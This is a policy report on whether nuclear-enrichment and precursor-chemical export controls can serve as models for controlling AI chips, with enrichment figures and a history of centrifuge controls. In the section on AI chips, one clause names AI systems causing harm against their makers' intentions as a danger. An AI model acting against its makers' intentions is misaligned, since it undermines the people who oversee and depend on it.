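# Nuclear enrichment and precursor-chemical controls as models for controlling AI hardware

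## Centrifuges, precursor chemicals and AI chips: what is controlled and why

Input control means restricting the equipment or materials needed to make a dangerous thing, instead of the thing itself. To slow the spread of nuclear weapons, governments have long licensed exports of gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that turn ordinary uranium into material for reactors or bombs. To reduce the supply of illegal drugs, they have long monitored the trade in precursors, the chemicals that drug makers start from. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to organisations in China of the processors most useful for artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers have since compared those chips with uranium, for example in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

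The reasoning goes back to June 1945, when scientists on the American bomb project sent the Secretary of War a paper now known as *The Franck Report* (1945), a few weeks before the first atomic test. They expected secrecy to protect the United States for a few years at most, because physicists in Britain, France, Germany and the Soviet Union already understood the fundamentals. They also imagined an enemy placing finished bombs in American cities ahead of an attack. If the knowledge has spread and the weapon is easy to hide, controls have to apply earlier in production. The scientists focused on uranium, which every bomb-maker would have to process in large quantities. They suggested that an international board could either ration the ore or let nations mine freely and account for every pound.

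A year later *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by a committee advising the State Department, said that protection against the misuse of atomic energy would be "vastly more difficult" if the energy could come "from clay or iron". But uranium was indispensable, and rich deposits of it formed only in special geological conditions. Input control works to the extent that makers cannot substitute something more common and must get the input from a supplier the government can influence.

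The Franck scientists saw two difficulties with rationing uranium ore that supply controls still face. Limits tight enough to prevent bombs would also have prevented nuclear power stations. The scientists also did not believe that the Western powers could corner the world's uranium, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and would surely find its own. They hoped instead for an agreement that every nation joined. The American chip rules of 2022 are the kind of control they doubted, because suppliers withhold chips from China without its agreement.

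### Uranium and the centrifuge

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. It is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, according to the physicist John Holdren in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026). When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 atom, the atom readily splits and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. Uranium-238 mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting, and natural uranium contains too much of it to make a bomb. An explosive becomes possible in theory at around 20% uranium-235, but it would need so much uranium that it would be barely practical. Weapon designers prefer more than 90%.

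Enrichment raises that percentage. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants separate them using their small difference in weight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Uranium Enrichment* (2020) describes how operators feed uranium as a gas into a spinning cylinder, where the heavier molecules drift towards the wall and the lighter ones collect near the centre. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade, where each machine passes its slightly enriched gas forward to the next and its slightly depleted gas back to the one before.

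The amount of natural uranium needed depends on the share of uranium-235 in the incoming material, or feed (x<sub>f</sub>), the product (x<sub>p</sub>), and the waste, or tails (x<sub>t</sub>). Because no uranium is lost in the process, each kilogram of product needs (x<sub>p</sub> − x<sub>t</sub>) / (x<sub>f</sub> − x<sub>t</sub>) kilograms of feed. For tails containing 0.3% uranium-235, Holdren calculates that a kilogram of 5% reactor fuel takes 11.75 kilograms of natural uranium and a kilogram of 93% bomb material takes 232.

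The separative work unit (SWU) measures the sorting. For P kilograms of product, T of tails and F of feed, the separative work is

P·V(x<sub>p</sub>) + T·V(x<sub>t</sub>) − F·V(x<sub>f</sub>), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches purity in either isotope. The formula doesn't depend on the machinery, so the same unit measures the work a product requires and the work a centrifuge delivers. A kilogram of 5% fuel takes 7.29 SWU and a kilogram of 93% material takes 202. A modern commercial centrifuge, about four metres tall, delivers about 50 SWU a year. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran's centrifuges each delivered somewhere between 0.8 and 10 SWU a year.

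Reactor fuel is closer to bomb material than it looks from these figures. By Holdren's calculation, enriching uranium to 5% takes 71% of the work needed to reach 93%. A count of atoms shows roughly why. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 860 of the other atoms to reach 5%, but only about 130 more to reach 93%. Ordinary power stations use fuel enriched to 3% to 5%, according to the US Department of Energy. *Uranium Enrichment*, published by the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, notes interest in fuel of close to 20% for certain reactors. By the same kind of calculation as Holdren's, making that fuel takes about 90% of the work needed to reach 93%. Even 90% uranium has a lawful use, since some research reactors burn it to produce medical isotopes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

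The same cascades can serve a power station or a weapons programme, but the weapons programme needs far less enrichment capacity. Holdren estimates that a large reactor uses 146,000 SWU a year, the output of about 2,900 modern centrifuges. A simple bomb takes around 10,000 SWU and a more efficient design about half that, so a plant that fuels one reactor could do the enrichment for 15 to 30 bombs a year. Iran's whole capacity before the strikes, an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, was too small to fuel its single power reactor. Even the lower estimate would, in theory, have been enough for about six simple bombs a year.

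Centrifuge plants are also easier to conceal than the gaseous diffusion plants they replaced, which forced uranium gas through porous walls. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2004), an American research group, warned that centrifuges need far less energy and space, and that a country could spread them over several sites. On Holdren's figures, the centrifuges for a large reactor draw about two megawatts, which is little for an industrial plant. This is a good reason to control the machines as well as the ore. Many countries have uranium ore, but a cascade needs many highly specialised machines, and someone has to obtain the parts long before there is a hidden plant to find.

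### Precursors and methylamine

Illegal drugs present much the same problem on a smaller scale, because laboratories are hidden and recipes circulate. For heroin and cocaine, governments can target the crops, since chemicals only help turn the plants into the final product. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) explains that chemicals are the essential components of synthetic drugs, so there is no crop to destroy.

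A second reason for the police to focus on the chemicals is that drug makers often have to get them, directly or through intermediaries, from lawful companies. The United Nations' *Precursor control* (2014) cites a remark from the 1990s by the Chemical Action Task Force, a body set up by the G7 countries, that this purchase is one of the few points where trafficking meets legitimate commerce. A legitimate seller has an address, keeps invoices and can lose a licence. *Chemical Controls* (2002), a chapter of the State Department's International Narcotics Control Strategy Report (INCSR), gives the aim as allowing a sale only where the parties have established a legitimate end use.

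Methylamine is a precursor with many legitimate uses. Manufacturers ship it as a liquefied gas or dissolved in water. *Monomethylamine anhydrous (MMA)*, from the American producer Eastman, lists more than 70 applications in pharmaceuticals, farm chemicals, surfactants (the active ingredients of detergents) and explosives. *Monomethylamine sol. app. 40%*, from the German company BASF, adds solvents and oil refining. BASF sells it in packages ranging from a quarter of a kilogram to 180-kilogram drums. RCF, an Indian maker, delivers it by road tanker and lists dyestuffs among the industries it supplies.

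Methylamine is also a precursor of methamphetamine, so it is on List I, the stricter of the two American lists of drug chemicals. The two lists together cover 50 substances. According to *Chemical Controls*, a presentation for the Drug Enforcement Administration (Amin, 2025), manufacturers, distributors, importers and exporters of List I chemicals must register, keep records and report suspicious orders.

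Precursor controls rely on paperwork of this sort because testing a chemical doesn't show what it will be used for. Inspectors can sample uranium and measure how far it has been enriched, and 60% material needs an explanation in a country whose reactors use 5%. But a drum of methylamine holds the same liquid whether it is going to a pesticide factory or an illegal laboratory, so the regulator can only judge the buyer, the quantity and the stated purpose of the order.

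### AI chips, training and compute

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations needed to train and use AI, and is normally installed in a data centre. AI chips descend from graphics processing units, which engineers designed to draw images. AI researchers began using these units around 2010 because they could do many simple calculations at once. Sastry and colleagues describe AI development as depending on data, algorithms and compute (the amount of calculation available or used), with skilled people needed for all three.

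A current AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with the user's input. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the weights to produce an answer without changing them.

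Sastry and colleagues estimate that a leading training system of the early 2020s used tens of thousands of chips, while running a single copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen. But popular models run in many copies, so by 2024 most AI compute already went to inference. Restricting chips therefore affects how widely someone can use AI as well as what they can train.

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A leading chip of 2023 could do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> of them in a second. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take one such chip over 3,000 years. If 20,000 of them ran at full speed, they could finish it in about two months, though real systems run slower than that. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American companies to notify the government of any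 model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Developers buy chips on this scale because more compute has reliably given them better models. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to early 2023, and that basic measures of performance improved smoothly as compute grew. They also acknowledge that some specialised systems have achieved impressive results with much less. In 1946 one could say without qualification that a bomb required uranium. The equivalent claim about AI, that capable systems require large amounts of compute, is true at the frontier but less so for systems below it.

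Chips are the natural target for controls because they are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and while it is running one person's calculation it cannot run anyone else's. Data and algorithms have neither property, because anyone can copy them almost for free once they are published. The American government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption method.

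Weights are also files, but the comparison with uranium is weaker for them because they are the product rather than an ingredient. Each additional kilogram of bomb material takes another 202 SWU, whereas a trained model can be copied without more training and the copy needs only chips to run.

Large clusters of AI chips are more conspicuous than uranium enrichment because they use more power. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a system of 20,000 chips announced in 2023 would draw more than 25 megawatts, over ten times what the centrifuges that enrich fuel for a large reactor need. A single chip is harder to detect because it emits no radiation that a detector at a port could pick up.

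The purpose of chip controls is harder to define. A bomb needs uranium above a known enrichment, and methamphetamine is one particular molecule. Sastry and colleagues list dangers that include mass surveillance, large influence campaigns, help with biological weapons and AI systems that cause harm against their makers' intentions. The American rules were meant more narrowly to slow the technical and above all the military progress of rival states. The uses of concern run on the same hardware as internet search, speech recognition and translation, and no measurement of a chip can distinguish them. The rules instead restrict chips by performance and exempt consumer products such as gaming chips.

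The three inputs also differ in how many firms make them and in the grounds on which a seller has to turn a buyer away:

| Input | Product feared | Legal uses | Who makes the input | Who is refused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas centrifuges | Uranium for nuclear weapons | Fuel for power and research reactors | A small number of enrichment companies and state programmes | Buyers in countries that do not accept international inspections |
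| Methylamine | Methamphetamine | Pesticides, medicines, solvents, dyes, explosives | Chemical companies in many countries, among them Eastman, BASF and RCF | Buyers who cannot show a legitimate use |
| AI chips | AI with military or other dangerous uses | Search, translation, chatbots, research, health care | A few designers, led by Nvidia; one company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced ones | Organisations in China, under the American rules of October 2022 |

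## Three views on whether the model transfers to AI

People have drawn three conclusions from the same facts about centrifuges, precursors and chips. Some researchers think chips suit input control at least as well as centrifuges do, and propose nuclear-style rules for chips. Others, including scholars of earlier controls and analysts of trade with China, expect such rules only to delay the buyers they target. Critics of the comparison think chips are the wrong kind of good for such controls. These positions overlap more than the dispute suggests, partly because the participants do not all want to keep chips from the same buyers.

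### Chips as the new centrifuges

Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of compute. Because chips are physical objects that draw a lot of power, compute is excludable and, in large amounts, detectable. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count the chips and check their speed, memory and how fast they exchange data. Finally, very few companies supply it. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, and in 2020 TSMC made about 90% of the advanced chips that came from contract manufacturers. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

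Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a new supplier cannot appear quickly. Methylamine has no choke point like this.

Sastry and colleagues also rate data, algorithms and skilled people on the four properties, and only compute scores high on all of them. They therefore argue that if a government wants to govern AI through its inputs, chips give it more leverage than the other three. They would reserve such controls for harms too large for anyone to remedy afterwards.

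An appendix to their paper compares chips with uranium. In both industries, a long and expensive process produces a scarce input, which enrichment or training then turns into something harmless or dangerous. They note that the match is inexact. Chips do the processing, so they are closer to centrifuges. The data centre corresponds to the enrichment plant, and data is the material that passes through it. The difference matters for policy because a bomb uses up its uranium, whereas a smuggled chip, like a smuggled centrifuge, keeps working.

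Those who think the model transfers take encouragement from the nuclear record. Governments track uranium from the mine onwards with export licences, serial numbers, remote monitoring and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and no case of nuclear terrorism has occurred in nearly 80 years. Sastry and colleagues say that these arrangements "likely deserve some credit". A stronger claim would be hard to support, since North Korea built weapons despite them and terrorists face obstacles besides export rules.

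They acknowledge that the comparison fails in some respects. Enriched uranium has fewer possible uses than a capable model, and chip inspectors would have no radioactivity to detect. Most importantly, a bomb design alone has often not been enough to build a bomb, but once a developer releases a model's weights, someone with moderate expertise can skip the expensive step of training it.

They think chips may have an advantage over nuclear goods because their production is more concentrated. Each item on the dual-use list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the governments that coordinate nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking have only one. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of chips, because it sets the narrowest steps in chipmaking against industrial goods that have many other customers. The chip's counterpart is the finished centrifuge,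 which few organisations make.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes the comparison more literally. It urges governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium" and also cites controls on chemical-weapon precursors. Under its proposal, a seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Companies with a good record could earn an exemption if they reported every resale or relocation. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there and that owners had scrapped the ones they declared obsolete.

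Engineers can also build controls into chips, which they cannot do with uranium. A chip could estimate its location from signal delays, or require periodic reauthorisation, and stop working if someone moved it without permission. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but do not claim they would end it.

They are concerned with terrorist groups and small pariah states. They hope that China would guard its own chips for the same reason that the United States once helped Russia secure Soviet uranium, which is that neither government gains if such things are lost or diverted. Their evidence that chips matter is a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to build a model and its scores on standard tests. That is good evidence about what it takes to build the best models, but weaker evidence about how little compute a terrorist would need.

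Two further proposals use chips as a reward. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is modeled on "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower promised to promote the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while containing its dangers. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), O'Keefe asks participating states to regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits broadly, and coordinate to restrict the supply of essential inputs to nonparticipating states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adapts the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept inspections. Under Belfield's proposal, only countries that met the standards of an international AI agency could import the most advanced chips. The proposal would start with a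 registry of individually numbered chips and add random audits later.

Under either scheme a country could get chips by accepting the rules, so the control would depend partly on consent, which the Franck scientists thought essential. Belfield also says his argument would weaken if more compute stopped producing better models, or if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made giant data centres unnecessary.

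The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out detailed chip rules in Plan A (2026), its proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. Scott Alexander, who helped write the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, defends the rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would all register with the government and admit inspectors. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, the chips would carry software that let either government stop them from running. The rules are meant to let each side know where all the chips are, so that neither has to trust the other.

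Alexander likens this to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories register and accept inspections, pharmacies do much the same, and each sale to a patient goes into a database that doctors can consult. A month's supply of Xanax still costs $14. He admits that doctors and patients find the system extremely burdensome, with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. But he thinks the chip rules would be easier to impose, because there are fewer chip factories than Xanax factories and bigger companies own them. He also considers the plan's ban on training new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, a real loss of freedom.

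He compares burdens because he was answering people who had called the plan Orwellian. He does not ask how much of the medicine reaches people without a prescription, which one would want to know before copying the system to keep chips from particular buyers.

### Delay without prevention

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that many states' own engineers could build a simple gas centrifuge. Export controls can deny a state the best machines and the shortcuts that come with foreign help. They cannot stop a government willing to develop a modest machine at home, so prevention ultimately depends on whether governments want the bomb. If Kemp is right, centrifuge controls, the main precedent for chip controls, can only delay such a government.

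During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee known as CoCom to agree which technologies to withhold from the Soviet bloc. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) conclude that effective controls were difficult to devise against the Soviet Union and are more difficult against China. They contrast this with the confident reception of recent American measures, which commentators called "a painful blow" to China's chip industry and a "lethal blow" to the telecoms company Huawei.

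*The End of Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, gives one reason controls are harder now: no Iron Curtain separates China from the West, and goods and people move between them constantly. In the early 2000s the Commerce Department tried to limit Chinese access to high-performance processors, and some officials talked of keeping China "two generations behind". But there were too many chips to restrict, and older ones could substitute for newer ones. The attempt also led China to try harder to build its own industry.

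Sastry and colleagues answer part of this. The processors of the early 2000s were ordinary computer chips, whereas AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A government that restricts only AI chips therefore leaves almost all of the chip trade alone. The concern about the effect on Chinese industry is harder to answer.

In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro (2026) describes how he thinks American controls strengthened a Chinese competitor. Five years earlier, Nvidia dominated the Chinese market for AI chips, and Chinese developers wrote their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The controls then made future supplies uncertain, and a company cannot plan a billion-dollar data centre around a chip that may become illegal to buy. Customers turned to Huawei, which spent more on research, raised its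 output and improved its chips. Castro accepts that the controls delayed projects and left Chinese firms with less capable technology, but he argues that "delays are not the same as strategic success" if they produce a stronger competitor. He is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research organisation whose supporters include corporations.

Supporters of the controls reply that China would have done this anyway. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington research group, points out that Beijing has been funding its chip industry since 2014, years before the American rules. It argues that well-aimed controls "delay and degrade" China's ability to train and use advanced AI, and are worth having even if imperfect. The 2014 date counts against the claim that the controls created China's ambition, but Castro's argument is mostly about customers.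 A government can subsidise a chipmaker for years without persuading buyers to give up a better foreign product, and the controls helped get buyers to switch.

The officials who wrote the 2022 rules seem to have foreseen the problem. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, they wanted to deny China high-end chips, the design tools and manufacturing equipment to make its own, and the components to make that equipment. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* found that China lost access to equipment it needs for the next generation of chips but invested more in its own industry, while American firms lost sales that would have helped pay for their own next generation.

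How long a delay might last depends on how fast AI developers reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose the compute needed halves every *h* years, and controls limit a buyer to 1/*k* of what it needs today. If its supply stays fixed, the buyer reaches the capability *h* × log<sub>2</sub>(*k*) years late. With a halving time of one year, a buyer limited to an eighth of the compute is three years late, and each further halving of its supply adds only one year. Even strict controls can therefore lose their effect over time. These numbers are illustrative, and the delay is shorter if the buyer's supply grows.

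This matters less if the goal is to stay ahead. Sastry and colleagues note that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls over time, while the compute needed for the best models rises. A buyer short of chips might reach last year's level and still be behind. Controls could therefore preserve an American lead for as long as the shortage lasted, even if they failed to keep a particular dangerous capability from China.

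The main issue then becomes how a government uses the time. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) argues that controls must slow China significantly and give the United States time to strengthen its own position, and that current policy falls short on both. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but "cannot secure lasting U.S. leadership", and recommends targeted restrictions alongside sustained investment in American innovation.

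Many advocates of chip controls would accept much of this. Sastry and colleagues, for example, suggest that controls may affect when a capability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads. They want governments to use the delay to build defences. Nearly all the evidence that controls only cause delay also concerns large states with engineers and money. That evidence counts strongly against the hope of holding back China, but much less against the plan of Hendrycks and colleagues to keep chips from terrorists, who are not going to manufacture advanced chips themselves.

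### The wrong kind of good

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the objections to doing so. Several critics, including Kaushik (2023) and Sepasspour (2023), begin by noting that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, like electricity.

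Refusing to sell a country chips therefore harms it far more than refusing to sell it centrifuges. A country without an enrichment plant can still buy fuel for its nuclear power stations. Without AI chips, it may lose their use in hospitals, factories and schools as well as any military use, unless it can rent them abroad. This gives it more reason to evade the control and a better claim that the control is unfair. Hatz notes that proposals for a club of advanced states risk dividing the world into those with the technology and those without, a complaint people also make about the nuclear rules.

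Another difference is that governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies lead the development of AI and sell chips for profit. According to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026), Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips for 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. It is hard to think of a nuclear buyer on that scale that was refused. Companies with this much at stake have a strong incentive to lobby against a restriction and to design products that fall just within its limits.

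Castro argues against the controls on security grounds as well as commercial ones. The United States had influence over Chinese developers while they wrote their software for Nvidia's platform. If they move to Huawei's chips, it loses that influence along with American companies' revenue. The nuclear trade has a similar argument, since a country that can buy reactor fuel has less reason to build centrifuges. But the seller of reactor fuel keeps the centrifuges that could enrich it further, while a company that sells AI chips to keep a customer dependent is supplying the equivalent of the centrifuges themselves.

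Anyone who copies a trained model's weights avoids the controls on the chips used to train it, a problem that Sastry and colleagues concede has no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation. They add that some dangerous models may never need many chips. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 required. A harmful model trained on biological data might need as few, and a rule aimed at the largest data centres would miss it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that American policy towards China is based on a hardware-centred view of AI that changes in the technology have made outdated.

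Other objections are political. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima convinced governments that nuclear weapons were dangerous, and several scholars in Hatz's review observe that no such agreement exists about AI. Stewart (2023), whom Sastry and colleagues cite, writes that the nuclear rules developed as a patchwork over decades in response to crises. AI may change too fast for institutions that form this way.

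Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also in Hatz's review, compare the NPT with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The plan built on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an interest in keeping the bomb from anyone else. A chip regime that one country designs to protect its own lead looks more like the Baruch Plan than the NPT.

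Some of these objections weaken the case for chip controls more than others. Hatz places Stewart and Kaushik among the critics of an "IAEA for AI", which would inspect the technology as a whole. Stewart's objection that AI is digital and hard to detect applies mainly to software, and advocates of chip controls agree with it, citing it as one reason to control hardware. The objections about general use and copying are more damaging, because they would hold even if inspectors could find every chip in the world.

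Hatz replies that the differences between nuclear technology and AI can also be instructive, since it is useful to learn that a nuclear method will not work for AI. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to avoid proposals that lock in one country's advantage. Nuclear history also supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for thinking about rivalry between states. It makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, too, because serious people in the 1940s proposed handing the most dangerous technology of their time to an international body.

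This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it supports less strongly the claim that chip controls will work, because a comparison can be instructive even when it shows that the original should not be copied. Hatz does note one practical result of the differences, which is that researchers who found they could not verify software the way inspectors verify warheads turned to physical inputs, and so to chips.

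### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about five questions of fact. The oldest is whether the earlier controls worked. Advocates point to how few states have nuclear weapons, while Kemp points to how many could build a centrifuge without help. Choosing between these views requires comparing programmes that had foreign help with those that did not. Chemical controls can be tested differently, because they took effect on known dates and there are records of the drug's price and purity before and after.

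It also matters whether officials can tell AI chips from other chips and track them after the sale. Hendrycks and colleagues assume they can, given licences, visits and chips that report their location. The American experience with processors in the early 2000s suggests their ability to do so depends on how small and distinct a class of chips they try to control.

A buyer who cannot import chips may be able to make them or rent them. Castro thinks the controls are pushing China towards making its own. If China makes enough chips and they are good enough, the choke points in Taiwan and the Netherlands will lose their value. Renting is quicker, because a company can use chips in another country's data centre over the internet, whereas a drug maker or bomb programme must physically possess its inputs.

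The argument about copying depends on how much someone can do with a stolen or published model and few chips. Chip controls could still partly constrain China, which would want millions of copies, but they could become ineffective against terrorists, whom Hendrycks and colleagues most want to stop and who might need only one.

All these proposals require the suppliers to stay united. For several years American politicians of both parties agreed on restricting chip sales to China, but Esposito and Sergi describe a three-way standoff by April 2026 between Congress, the White House and the chip industry. In December 2025 the Trump administration had dropped its predecessor's presumption against selling the H200 to China, in return for 25% on each shipment. A year later Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described American policy as undecided between making deals with China and enforcing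 the controls.

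## How the controls on gas centrifuges were built

Secrecy came before export controls. Until 1953 the United States classified its atomic technology and made no effort to sell it. According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history of nuclear supply rules that draws on newly opened British archives, the government declassified information about atomic energy after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, and companies gradually began to export.

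Britain also kept its weapons work secret, but it needed export licensing for materials that laboratories and industry used too. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a study of British export controls in the Cold War, describes the licensing policy of 1950. Officials generally refused atomic materials to Eastern Europe, allowed them to the United States and some Commonwealth countries, and judged other orders by the buyer's country, the quantity and the purpose. Even for Eastern Europe, they expected to allow half a kilogram of thorium nitrate for laboratory analysis, but probably not half a tonne.

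Secrecy protected the centrifuge poorly once companies began to build it commercially, because engineers and suppliers in several countries had to know parts of the design. In 1974 the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan gave his government centrifuge designs from URENCO, the enrichment venture of Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He went home the next year to run Pakistan's programme, and by 1977 he was using his contacts among URENCO's European suppliers to buy equipment. Because he still had to obtain this equipment after he had the designs, governments had a second chance to stop him.

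### Inspection as a condition of sale

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force on 5 March 1970. Under Article III.2, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), a supplier may send uranium or plutonium to a country without nuclear weapons only under safeguards, which are inspections and material accounting carried out by the IAEA. The same condition applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce enriched uranium or plutonium.

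The treaty did not define "especially designed or prepared", so an exporter who read the phrase strictly risked losing orders to one who read it loosely. In 1971 the main suppliers began meeting under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a common reading. The IAEA published their conclusions on 3 September 1974, according to EDAM, a Turkish research centre. The conclusions consisted of two memoranda, one on nuclear materials and one on equipment. People call the result the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

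The Zangger Committee still revises the list, which covers only items designed or adapted for nuclear work. In the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), 39 governments, including China, Russia and the United States, removed a type of infrared analyser. Plants that make heavy water, which some reactors need, use these analysers, but nobody designs them specially for that purpose. This rule keeps the list short and leaves most industrial trade unrestricted, but it also excludes ordinary goods that would work in nuclear plants.

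The committee's other weakness in the 1970s was that its rules applied only to parties to the treaty, which France, an important exporter, had not joined. Stewart reports that contemporaries described the list as a lowest common denominator.

### India's test and the guidelines of 1978

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it had built with the help of Canadian and American technology. Canada had agreed to supply one of the reactors before the IAEA existed, so no safeguards applied to it. The explosive was plutonium, which reactors produce without centrifuges. But the test showed that a country could turn peaceful nuclear imports into a bomb, which worried suppliers of every kind of nuclear equipment.

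The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to talks that began in London in 1975. Eight more governments joined, and the participants became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). They agreed on their own trigger list and conditions of sale, which appear in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978). The buyer's government had to accept safeguards, protect the goods from theft and promise not to use them for any nuclear explosive. Suppliers also promised restraint in selling enrichment technology.

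Two conditions dealt with enrichment in more detail. A buyer had to promise not to use an imported plant, or any plant based on its technology, to enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent. This limit was weaker than it sounds, because most of the enrichment work needed to make bomb material is done by the time uranium reaches 20%. The other condition extended safeguards to plants of the same type that the buyer built during an agreed period, so that the buyer could not avoid inspection by copying an imported plant.

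The guidelines required safeguards on what a supplier sent and on copies of it, but not on the buyer's other nuclear activity. A country could admit inspectors to an imported plant and keep them out of one it had built with other parts. Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Poland and the Soviet Union wrote to the IAEA in favour of safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activity, known as full-scope safeguards. Britain, Canada and the United States wanted this too, but France would not agree. After 1977 the full group did not meet again for more than thirteen years.

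### From whole plants to parts and tools

The trigger list omitted some goods that could be used for enrichment, including inverters. An inverter, or frequency changer, controls the speed of an electric motor by changing the frequency of its current. Lifts and many other machines use inverters, and certain high-frequency models can also drive centrifuges. British officials learned as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters for enrichment. They filed such goods under "grey areas", meaning items with respectable uses outside the nuclear industry and more sensitive ones within it.

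The NSG was not meeting, so Britain acted alone. It asked other manufacturers to stop supplying Pakistan, and in 1978 it decided to put inverters under its own export controls. An official in the Department of Trade reluctantly accepted the controls. He doubted they would work and worried about their effect on other trade, so he assumed that officials would refuse a licence only for inverters that "could be used and are likely to be used with gas centrifuges".

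Britain then approached five countries that it believed made suitable inverters, and planned to approach six more that it thought might make them. It left out others, including China, India and the Soviet Union, that could probably have made them if they wished. Denying Pakistan one fairly ordinary electrical device therefore required help from at least five other countries.

Britain revised its list again in November 1979, adding uranium hexafluoride, pressure gauges and other equipment for centrifuge plants. Uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, has few buyers outside the nuclear industry, whereas pressure gauges are common industrial instruments. In Parliament, the MP Frank Allaun asked whether the government had acted because URENCO's Dutch partners had failed to tell it about Khan until that summer. Cecil Parkinson, a trade minister, denied this and said the additions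 came from a continuous technical review, which took account of non-proliferation.

Parkinson denied a link to the Dutch failure, but he did not say that Pakistan had played no part in the review. It probably had, since Britain had been following Pakistan's purchases for three years and had already restricted inverters because of them.

International rules changed more slowly. Until 1984 the Zangger list contained only a general entry for equipment especially designed or prepared to separate uranium isotopes, so each government decided for itself which parts counted. Britain proposed more specific controls on centrifuge components in 1981, and 15 governments adopted them in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding Export of Nuclear Material* (1984). The new text listed rotating parts, such as rotor tubes, bellows and end caps, and stationary parts, such as bearings and motor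 stators. It also covered equipment around the machines, including piping, frequency changers, and the systems that feed in and remove the gas.

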